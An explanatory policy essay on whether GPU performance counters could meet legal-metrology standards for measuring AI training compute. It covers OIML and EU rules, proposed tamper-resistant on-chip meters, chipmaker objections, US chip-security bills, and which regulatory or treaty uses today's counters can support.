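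The International Organisation of Legal Metrology (OIML), an intergovernmental body, publishes model rules for countries to adopt. Its *General requirements for software controlled measuring instruments* (2023), known as D 31, covers software in every kind of instrument. The EU's Measuring Instruments Directive, *Directive 2014/32/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), is binding law and sets essential requirements. WELMEC's *Guide 7.2 Software Guide* (2026), an advisory text from Europe's legal metrology authorities, explains how to examine software against those requirements.

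### Error limits and risk classes

The maximum permissible error is the largest deviation the rules allow from a known reference value. The directive has three accuracy classes for electricity meters, with limits of 3.5%, 2% and at most 1% at ordinary temperatures.

An accuracy test doesn't show whether someone could alter the software afterwards, so examiners also check the software, in more depth where the risk of fraud is higher. The factors OIML lists include the value of what the instrument measures, the motive to cheat, whether the instrument is a general-purpose computer, and whether anyone can repeat the measurement or check it later. At the normal level of examination, an examiner reads the maker's documents and tests the instrument's functions. At the raised level, the examiner may also trace a measurement through the source code, from the port that receives the sensor's data to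 the display.

WELMEC's guide sets requirements for four risk classes, B to E. In classes D and E, the maker has to consider attacks beyond the guide's list of common ones. In class E, the maker also has to hand over the source code.

A compute meter would belong in class D or E. It would run on general-purpose computers that the developer controls, nobody could repeat a training run that took months, and a false reading could spare the developer costly obligations.

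### An electricity meter from application to certificate

One of OIML's examples is an electricity meter with a display and an optical port through which other devices can read the results. Its software accepts only commands that request a valid quantity, and returns an error message for any other. A switch inside the sealed housing selects one of two modes. In the free mode, a command can adjust the calibration factor, the number that converts the sensor's signal into energy. In the secured mode, the meter ignores that command, so anyone changing the factor has to break the seal first.

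Before selling such a meter, the maker needs type approval, which covers the design and not each unit. The maker submits a working specimen and documents that include

- a list of the legally relevant software modules, meaning those that affect the result or protect it
- every command that each interface accepts, and its effect
- the protected parameters, such as the calibration factor, and the means of protecting them
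- a description of the hardware, the operating system's security and the accuracy of the calculations
- instructions for displaying the software's version number or checksum on a meter in use.

The maker must also attest that the meter has no hidden commands or functions. The examiner then tries to defeat the protections, for example by sending undocumented commands, changing a protected parameter, or editing stored data to see whether the software detects the change. If the meter passes, the certificate lists the approved software versions and explains how to check the seals and logs.

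The maker can reduce the software under legal control by separating the legally relevant modules from the rest. A protective interface between them passes on only documented commands. If the maker can't separate them, all the software becomes legally relevant. Version numbers can reflect this separation. In OIML's example of a flow computer, the first part of the number identifies the software that counts pulses and the last part identifies the language of the menus, so an inspector can see which has changed.

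Any change to a legally relevant parameter must leave evidence. A simple meter can use a non-resettable event counter that advances with each change. The maker permanently marks the counter's starting value on the meter, and a different value on the display is equivalent to a broken seal. A more complex meter keeps an audit trail, a log of the time of each change and the old and new values. Software updates must leave this log intact.

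### Updates and inspections

OIML allows two ways of updating legally relevant software. After a verified update, nobody may use the meter for legal purposes until it has passed a new inspection. A traced update needs no new inspection, because the meter checks that the software comes from the certificate's owner and is unaltered, then logs the old and new versions. If a check fails, the meter keeps the old version or stops measuring. For both kinds of update, the new version must conform to the approved type and appear in the certificate.

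| Change to the electricity meter | What it requires |
|---|---|
| New way of calculating consumption | Approval of the new version, then a verified or traced update |
| Another version that the certificate already lists | A verified or traced update |
| New calibration factor | Normally a new inspection, but no new type approval |
| New software outside the legally relevant part | Neither, if the separation remains intact |

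Type approval doesn't show that each unit works, so units also undergo verification, in which an inspector compares the meter with its certificate, checks the seals, reads the software version and the log, and compares a measurement with a reference. National law determines when verification must be repeated. Market surveillance authorities also check whether instruments on sale or in use match the approved type.

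OIML's 2023 edition also describes remote verification. An inspector sends the instrument a random number, and the instrument proves its identity by signing that number with its private key. The inspector can then retrieve the log or start a test inside the instrument, such as having a scale weigh a built-in weight.

Legal metrology also gets help from people with opposing interests. A customer can see a shop scale's display and may complain if it looks wrong. WELMEC makes the instrument's user responsible for regularly checking its physical seals. In an AI data center, the user is the developer, and there is usually no customer to notice an error. A regulator would therefore have to rely more on logs and remote checks than an inspector of scales does.

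### The requirements applied to a GPU counter

The table applies the main requirements to an H100 in ordinary operation, with DCGM reading its tensor activity through the standard driver.

| Requirement | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A defined quantity with a reference value | Partly met | Matrix multiplications of known size provide a reference, but the law doesn't define which operations the meter should count |
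| Error within a legal limit | Partly met | Nvidia's tests showed small errors for large multiplications, but there is no legal limit, and the reading doesn't show the number format |
| Complete documentation, with no hidden functions | Unmet | Nvidia defines the reading but doesn't publish the hardware events behind it or explain its internal commands |
| Separate legally relevant software | Unmet | The driver that helps to take the reading also runs the GPU |
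| Software identification | Partly met | Driver, firmware and DCGM have version numbers, but the metering functions have none of their own, and an altered driver can display an official number |
| Protective interface | Unmet | Ordinary commands can stop the counters or change what they count |
| Protected parameters | Unmet | The owner can change the selected event and the sampling interval |
| Log of changes | Unmet | There is no public sign that the GPU records when its counters stopped |
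| Seals | Partly met | Signature checks protect the GPU's firmware, but nothing seals the driver or the counter settings |
| Controlled updates | Partly met | The GPU rejects firmware that Nvidia hasn't signed, but the owner can install an altered driver |
| Protected storage and transmission | Unmet | Readings carry no signature or serial number, so the owner can edit or delete them |
| A running total that nobody can reset | Unmet | DCGM reports averages over short intervals |
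| Verification in use | Partly met | An inspector can run a test of known size, but can't get an attestation report while the counters are available |

The counter fully meets none of the thirteen requirements. It partly meets six, mostly because of the arithmetic's predictability and Nvidia's signed firmware.

The lack of a reference standard for a FLOP is a minor problem, because a matrix multiplication of known size can serve the same purpose as the weights used to test a scale. OIML's definition of measurement also includes counting. The regulator would have to specify which operations to count and publish a set of test workloads.

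The problem of undocumented events is also solvable, because type approval doesn't require publication. Nvidia could confidentially show the examiner the event definitions, the firmware's source code and the full list of commands.

Separation is much harder. If the metering functions remain part of the driver, every driver release contains new legally relevant software and needs approval before anyone installs it. The operating system would also come under legal control. For a Unix-type system, OIML counts the legally relevant parts of the kernel, installed packages, libraries, user accounts and file permissions as part of the configuration, and requires a traceable record of changes. AI engineers change these all the time, so freezing the configuration would hamper their work, and logging every change would leave the inspector with thousands of entries to judge.

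In one of WELMEC's tests, the examiner logs in as administrator, changes some settings and checks that each change leaves a trace. On a GPU server, this test would expose the lack of evidence within minutes, because the examiner could pause DCGM, resume it and find only a few blank values, which the owner could then delete.

A physical seal on the server wouldn't solve this, because the owner can send a command without opening it. OIML accepts software seals, and its treatment of smartphones suggests how they could work for a GPU. A phone may be impossible to secure fully, so the measuring instrument signs the result before sending it to the phone. The phone can display the signed result but can't alter it without detection. If the GPU signed its own readings, the driver and the host computer could play the same role as the phone.

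Recent EU law also allows some meters to use a separate display. *Directive (EU) 2026/706 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) extends the rules to electric vehicle charging equipment. Charging stations may show the result on the vehicle's display or a smartphone, while gas and electricity meters still need their own displays, according to electrive's *Council of the European Union eases rules on replacing damaged charging cables* (2026).

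Signing alone would not be enough, however. If the owner could still make the counter record a different event, the GPU would sign a false number. The choice of event therefore has to be locked too.

### An accuracy class for compute

An accuracy class should apply to the count of executed operations, broken down by number format. Counting padding and recomputation would then not be an error, just as an electricity meter is correct to count the energy that an inefficient appliance wastes. Converting the meter's counts into the total counted under the AI Act would remain a separate step outside the meter.

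The error figures from Nvidia's tests suggest two classes. The error limits would be percentages of the known total and would apply to the average of ten runs of each test workload.

| Class | Maximum permissible error | Current readings that might qualify on accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Class 3 | 3% | An H100 in large matrix multiplications, if the format is known |
| Class 10 | 10% | A GB200 at an OFU of 20%, where an error of one percentage point makes the total 5% too low |
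| No class | None | Any chip whose mixture of BF16 and FP8 is unknown, because the total could be wrong by a factor of two |

Each class needs a minimum utilization, because an error of one percentage point changes the total by 10% when OFU is 10%, but barely matters on a busy chip.

The rules should also limit the average error across all workloads, perhaps to 1% for class 3, because a bias shared by every chip doesn't cancel out over a cluster. A maker could choose such a bias to please its customers while staying within the limit for each workload.

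A class 10 meter would be accurate enough for the European Commission's 30% margin. If it showed 10^25 FLOP, the chips would have executed between 9.1 × 10^24 and 1.11 × 10^25 FLOP. Even in the worst case, errors in the conversion or the list of chips could put the true legal total a further 17% above the provider's estimate, or a further 23% below it, without exceeding the margin. A class 3 meter would help mainly near the 10^25 threshold. Its reading of 9.8 × 10^24 could still represent 1.01 × 10^25 executed operations, so the law would have to specify whether the threshold applies to the reading or to the highest possible value.

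### Yearly chips and a small frozen meter

Critics could object that type approval is too slow for an industry that releases new chips about every year. A certificate for the H100 gives little assurance about a GB200, and a long examination could delay sales or leave the newest chips, which a developer would most want for a large training run, without meters.

The history of the EU directive partly supports this objection. The directive dates from 2014, but the amendment covering vehicle chargers came only in March 2026, and electrive reports that member states have 24 months to turn it into national law. A new category of instrument can therefore take many years to enter EU law. But legislators would have to add compute meters only once, and approving new models would not require new legislation. Guidance can change faster than the law. WELMEC published its latest software guide a year after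 the previous edition, and suggests keeping the older edition as a fallback for 18 months in case examiners run into problems.

Supporters of type approval can reply that only a small part of the GPU needs approval. Article 5 of the European Union's directive allows separate assessment of sub-assemblies, which are hardware units that work independently and combine with others to form an instrument. WELMEC's *General and Administrative Aspects* (2017) also describes voluntary evaluation and certificates for parts of an instrument.

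In a GPU, the approved part could consist of counters that track a fixed set of events, a running total for each number format, a log and a signing key. The driver could read the totals but not change them. Nvidia could then update the driver, DCGM and cuBLAS as often as it liked, because none of them could affect the reading. Some proposed secure meters follow this approach.

The reply is convincing for the totals, the log and the signing, but less so for the counters. The counters have to match the design of the tensor cores, which changes between generations, for example in the number of FLOP per instruction. A new number format also needs a new total. An examiner would therefore have to retest the connection between the tensor cores and the counters for every generation, even if the rest of the meter stayed the same.

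Running the retest's five workloads ten times each, at five minutes per run, would take a little over four hours per number format, or about 17 hours for four formats. Examining the design would take longer, especially in class E, but the examiner could start on the documents and test an early specimen before the chip went on sale. Nobody has yet tried to certify a GPU meter, so the delay is unknown.

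A frozen meter in new chips would not help with the GPUs that developers already own. Nvidia might be able to add a log and signed totals to those GPUs through a firmware update, since they already check signatures on their firmware. Whether Nvidia could then lock the existing counters depends on hardware details it hasn't published.

The AI Act also places its compute-reporting duty on the wrong company for type approval. The provider of a model has to report its compute, but only the chipmaker knows how the counters work and can fix their design. Makers of electricity meters seek approval because they can't otherwise sell their meters for billing in the EU. Nvidia would need a similar reason to seek approval, such as a legal duty on chipmakers or a rule that reports based on uncertified meters receive closer inspection.

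## Deciding which regulatory uses the counters can support

A certified compute meter is years away, so regulators who want readings sooner will have to use the counters in today's chips. An honest developer can already use these counters to estimate its training compute. But regulators can't use them to enforce a limit on an unwilling owner, and rival states can't use them to verify a treaty. The published proposals for these uses all involve changing the chip or adding hardware to it.

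### Proposals for metering on the chip

In 2024, Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, looked for technical safeguards that might justify exempting some chips from export controls, according to Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. Ansari reports that their working paper starts from the H100's existing counters, which track FLOP, instructions, memory accesses and data traffic, and suggests adding logic that would set maximum values according to a license. In a related scheme, a GPU whose license had expired would fall back to 1% of its normal performance. Intel already sells a product that unlocks chip features for a fee, so the basic idea is commercially viable.

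The H100 falls short of being a compute meter. Its tensor activity can be read across a whole fleet, but counting FLOPs by number format requires a profiler that disrupts training.

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) object in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that users can directly control and reset performance counters. They call for "secure meters", whose values users can't control. Kulp worked on both papers, and the two positions are compatible. The circuits that detect tensor-core activity could stay the same, but software would have to lose its control over the counters.

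*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding a separate "guarantee processor" to AI chips. It would sit with the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and check all instructions and data passing in or out, which would let it track FLOP without counting the same work twice. If someone broke into the enclosure, it would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip. One strong enclosure is easier to build than protection for thousands of small circuits, but a single flaw in it could defeat the whole system. Nobody has published how much passing all the chip's traffic through a second processor would slow the chip.

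Ansari recommends adapted counters for domestic rules in the near term, where computing providers cooperate, and enclosed guarantee processors for international verification later. The first recommendation is sound if "cooperate" means that providers want to report truthfully. A provider that merely complies with the law may still want its reported compute to be low.

### From performance counter to secure meter

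Today, software selects what an H100's counters record. In a secure meter, the chip's designer would permanently connect one counter to the matrix operations in each number format. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest metering instructions, memory transfers and traffic between chips. The counters would have to be large, because at the H100's BF16 peak, a 64-bit counter that advanced once per FLOP would overflow after about five hours. An 80-bit counter would last almost 39 years.

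The owner must not be able to stop or reset the counter. O'Gara and colleagues would allow a reset in special cases, such as the renewal of a license, but even that seems unnecessary. The licensing authority could subtract the previous reading from the current one, as utilities do with electricity meters. If the collector fails for three days, the next reading of the running total will still include the work done in that time.

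Switching off the chip must not erase the total. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but it is slow and wears out, so it can't record every operation. O'Gara and colleagues suggest copying the total to flash at intervals, such as once an hour, and adding a capacitor with enough energy for a final copy when the power fails. With hourly copies and no capacitor, an owner could keep nearly all the work out of the record by cutting the power 59 minutes after each copy.

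They also mention rounding the total up whenever the chip starts. With hourly copies and no capacitor, the chip would have to add a full hour of computation at peak speed to be safe, which is 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in BF16. If a GPU performed 10^21 FLOP in a training run, each restart would inflate its reading by as much as 0.36%. Ten restarts could therefore cause a larger error than the counter itself does.

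The meter also has to let inspectors verify that a reading is genuine. The chip would generate a private key that never leaves it, and a public registry would hold the matching key for checking signatures. The chip would sign a random number from the inspector, as in OIML's remote verification, but would include its current totals in the signed message so that the owner couldn't resend last month's lower reading. The driver could block the message but couldn't alter it unnoticed. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a signature is worth little if someone has corrupted the value before the chip signs it, so the connection between the counter and the signing circuit needs protection too.

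An owner with physical access could attack the chip itself, for example by disturbing its power supply at the moment it updates the total. Possible defenses include packaging that shows damage, a fine mesh that detects intrusion, and circuits that erase the private key. Many existing protections come from smart cards and other low-power devices, but an AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so its enclosure must also let out a lot of heat. Intrusion sensors need a battery during shipping and storage. Deriving the key from physical properties of the enclosure avoids this need, because opening the enclosure destroys the key even without power.

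The think tank CNAS (2024) recommends making chips tamper-evident first and tamper-proof in later generations. Tamper evidence, which means that an attack leaves lasting traces, would be enough where inspectors can occasionally examine the hardware. It suits a compute meter well because large falsifications require tampering with many chips. If every chip does the same amount of work, an owner who wants to hide four fifths of a run has to alter at least four fifths of the meters. An inspector who examined just two chips at random would find at least one altered meter with a probability of

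1 − 0.2^2 = 96%

This assumes that the inspector can recognize the traces and that the owner can't swap the chips before the visit.

### Cost and development time

The most specific overhead estimate is for another design by Petrie, which Ansari describes. The design spreads 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, and each block counts down a usage allowance and stops part of the chip when the allowance reaches zero. At up to 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would use up to 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari considers this budget tight because defenses against physical attacks need extra circuits, but even blocks four times as large would use only 2%. Chip area is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. Design, testing and the enclosure could cost much more, and there seem to be no published estimates for them.

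Ansari cites the CNAS estimate of 18 months to four years of development by leading chip firms, then another four years before enough chips have the new features. If the work began in January 2027, secure meters would become widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. A firmware update might bring a minimal licensing system to existing chips within about a year, because the H100 appears to have the necessary firmware checks and secure storage, but it would not give them a counter designed to resist tampering by the chips' owners.

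All of these figures are uncertain. Ansari treats the engineering figures as reported estimates that nobody has independently verified, and found in April 2026 that neither of the Petrie designs had been built or tested against physical attacks. No public prototype of a secure meter seems to have appeared since. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a follow-up to the guarantee-processor proposal, argues that the mechanism should be deployable by 2027 to be most useful. That goal now looks unrealistic for a version with strong physical protection, which Petrie and colleagues expected could take several years.

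### The chipmakers' objections

Nvidia's public case against built-in controls is mainly about security. In August 2025, its chief security officer wrote in a company blog post that backdoors and kill switches "would be a gift to hackers", according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). This is a serious objection to licenses that can stop a chip, because an attacker who stole the licensing authority's keys might be able to shut down whole data centers. The objection is weaker against a meter that only reports a total and has no command for changing how the chip works. But O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring hardware can leak information, and that the risk grows with the amount of data it can access.

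They also recall the Clipper chip of the 1990s, a US government design for telephones that let agencies listen in. Fears about privacy and technical weaknesses kept it from wide adoption. A meter that disclosed a few totals a month would reveal far less than a phone call, but foreign buyers might not believe that was all it did. China's cybersecurity regulator has already asked Nvidia whether a location feature could serve as a backdoor, which Nvidia denies, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

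The industry also objects that the technology may not work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called proposed chip-tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster it could implement them. Foster said Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment.

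Foster's account weakens the objection to location tracking but has little bearing on metering. A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a signed message quickly, since the reply can't travel faster than light. Ansari cites an estimate that the servers for such a system would cost less than $1 million over several years. But a secure FLOP count requires new circuits inside the chip, and it is fair to call those untested.

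### Bills and products in late 2026

The US bill behind this dispute is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. A House committee approved a version 42 to 0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that this version did not require chipmakers to build in location tracking or remote shutdown. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defense package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to*. Congress had not yet passed the package.

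The Chip Security Act concerns where chips are, and would not require them to report how much they compute. The committee's version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. A secure meter that still needs years of development would not qualify. Periodic inspections at the buyer's site would qualify, but Rehman objects that the text does not require them to be random or at short notice. An owner who knew the inspection date could move hidden chips elsewhere, which would also defeat an audit of compute.

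Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill requiring a license to operate advanced processors, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Each processor would have to verify its license before going online. This would move toward limits enforced on the chip, although a license that expires on a set date requires only a trustworthy clock, not a FLOP count.

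Nvidia's closest product is Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in December 2025 as optional software for monitoring GPUs across data centers. Customers install an agent that uses GPU readings to check the health, integrity and inventory of their chips. Eastland reports that Nvidia has now decided to require the software for "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, if they are outside the United States. The software can give their chips' locations to US government auditors.

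Fleet Intelligence could become a convenient way to collect compute readings from many sites in the same form. But the agent runs on the customer's machines, where an altered driver could supply false values. TRT World reported before the launch that the location feature relies on Nvidia's confidential-computing functions. Since full confidential mode disables the counters, it is unclear whether the software could provide a verified location and a tensor-activity reading at the same time.

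None of this gives Nvidia a strong reason to build a secure meter. CNAS (2024) suggested an incentive under which the Commerce Department would define a set of security and governance features and exempt chips that have them from new export restrictions. If those features included a secure meter, Nvidia could recover the cost of developing it through foreign sales.

### Four possible uses

The accuracy figures in the table are judgements, except for the Commission's 30% margin.

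| Use | Accuracy needed | Who might cheat | Today's counters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's own estimate | 30% for the whole estimate | Nobody; the risk is an honest mistake | Suffice, with corrections for format, padding and recomputation |
| An audited report | A factor of two for large omissions; about 10% near a threshold | A company that controls its own software | Help alongside other evidence |
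| A limit enforced on the chip | About 3%, with a separate count for each number format | An owner with administrator rights and physical access | Fail |
| Treaty verification between states | About 10% per chip, with a complete list of chips | A state with its own semiconductor laboratories | Fail |

The counters have a further advantage over formulas for a developer's own estimate, because they can improve a forecast while training is under way. Suppose a run has used 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP after ten days and the developer plans to train for 78 days in total. At the same rate, the run will finish at 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP, so the developer can foresee that it will cross the EU threshold and notify the Commission weeks beforehand.

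In an audited report, the counter reading is one of several pieces of evidence, and its usefulness depends on how precise the others are. Suppose electricity and network records allow an auditor to estimate a run's compute to within 25%, and the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. The run stayed under the threshold if the estimate is below 8 × 10^24 FLOP and crossed it if the estimate is above 1.33 × 10^25. Between these values, the outside evidence can't show whether the run crossed the threshold, so the auditor has to rely on counter readings that the developer could have changed. A regulator could require closer inspection, including surprise tests, of any run whose estimate falls in this range.

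Ansari expects companies to attack mainly through software, by modifying firmware where the checks are weak or by disguising their workloads. An auditor who controlled the driver and the monitoring agent, or who received readings from an independent operator, could therefore rule out the easiest falsifications without any new hardware. These measures would not cover chips that the developer had not declared.

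A limit enforced on the chip needs a better meter, because no auditor would check the reading against other evidence. Suppose a regulator gives each of 10,000 H100s an allowance of 10^21 FLOP, for a total of 10^25. At 40% tensor activity and 1,700 MHz in BF16, each chip would use up its allowance in about 31 days. If every meter read 3% too low, the cluster could exceed the limit by about 3%. A meter that read 3% too high would stop its chip almost a day early. Since the GPUs in a training run wait for one another, the first chip to stop could halt all 10,000. A meter that counted active cycles and assumed BF16 would let the developer do twice the permitted work in FP8.

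Today's counters are unsuitable for regulation even if they are accurate, because the owner can pause or reconfigure them. A secure meter would fix this but still wouldn't limit the compute used for a particular model. Generating text for customers would use up the same allowance as training, and a developer with 20,000 licensed chips could put 2 × 10^25 FLOP into one model. The regulator would also have to control which chips can work together. O'Gara and colleagues suggest also using secure meters to check that traffic between chips stays within an agreed limit.

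Policy researchers want on-chip metering most for treaties. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes compute as one of the most promising areas for verifying what frontier developers do, and Ansari rates metering a strong fit for treaties. But Ansari finds that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature. A memo on the guarantee-processor proposal, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), says governments need assurance that no credible effort could get around the rules. A state that owns the data centers could order its developers to change the driver and could stop anyone from reporting the fraud.

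A state could also edit the circuits of individual chips in a laboratory, but Ansari considers this impractical for thousands of them. A flaw inserted during design or manufacturing is a greater danger because it would affect every chip of that type. The country that makes the chips might give its own developers meters that read low, while a country that imports the chips might suspect a hidden off switch. Publishing the meter's design would help both countries check it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips could also reject any update that several countries had not jointly approved.

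Even a perfect meter measures only the chip that contains it. Twenty thousand undeclared H100s, working at the rate in the example above, would perform 10^25 FLOP in about 16 days without changing any declared total. Treaty inspectors would therefore need a registry that tracks chips from the factory and the right to search for undeclared data centers. A registry is practical while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari estimates that this concentration could erode by about 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one, which is roughly when secure meters would become widespread if work on them began now.
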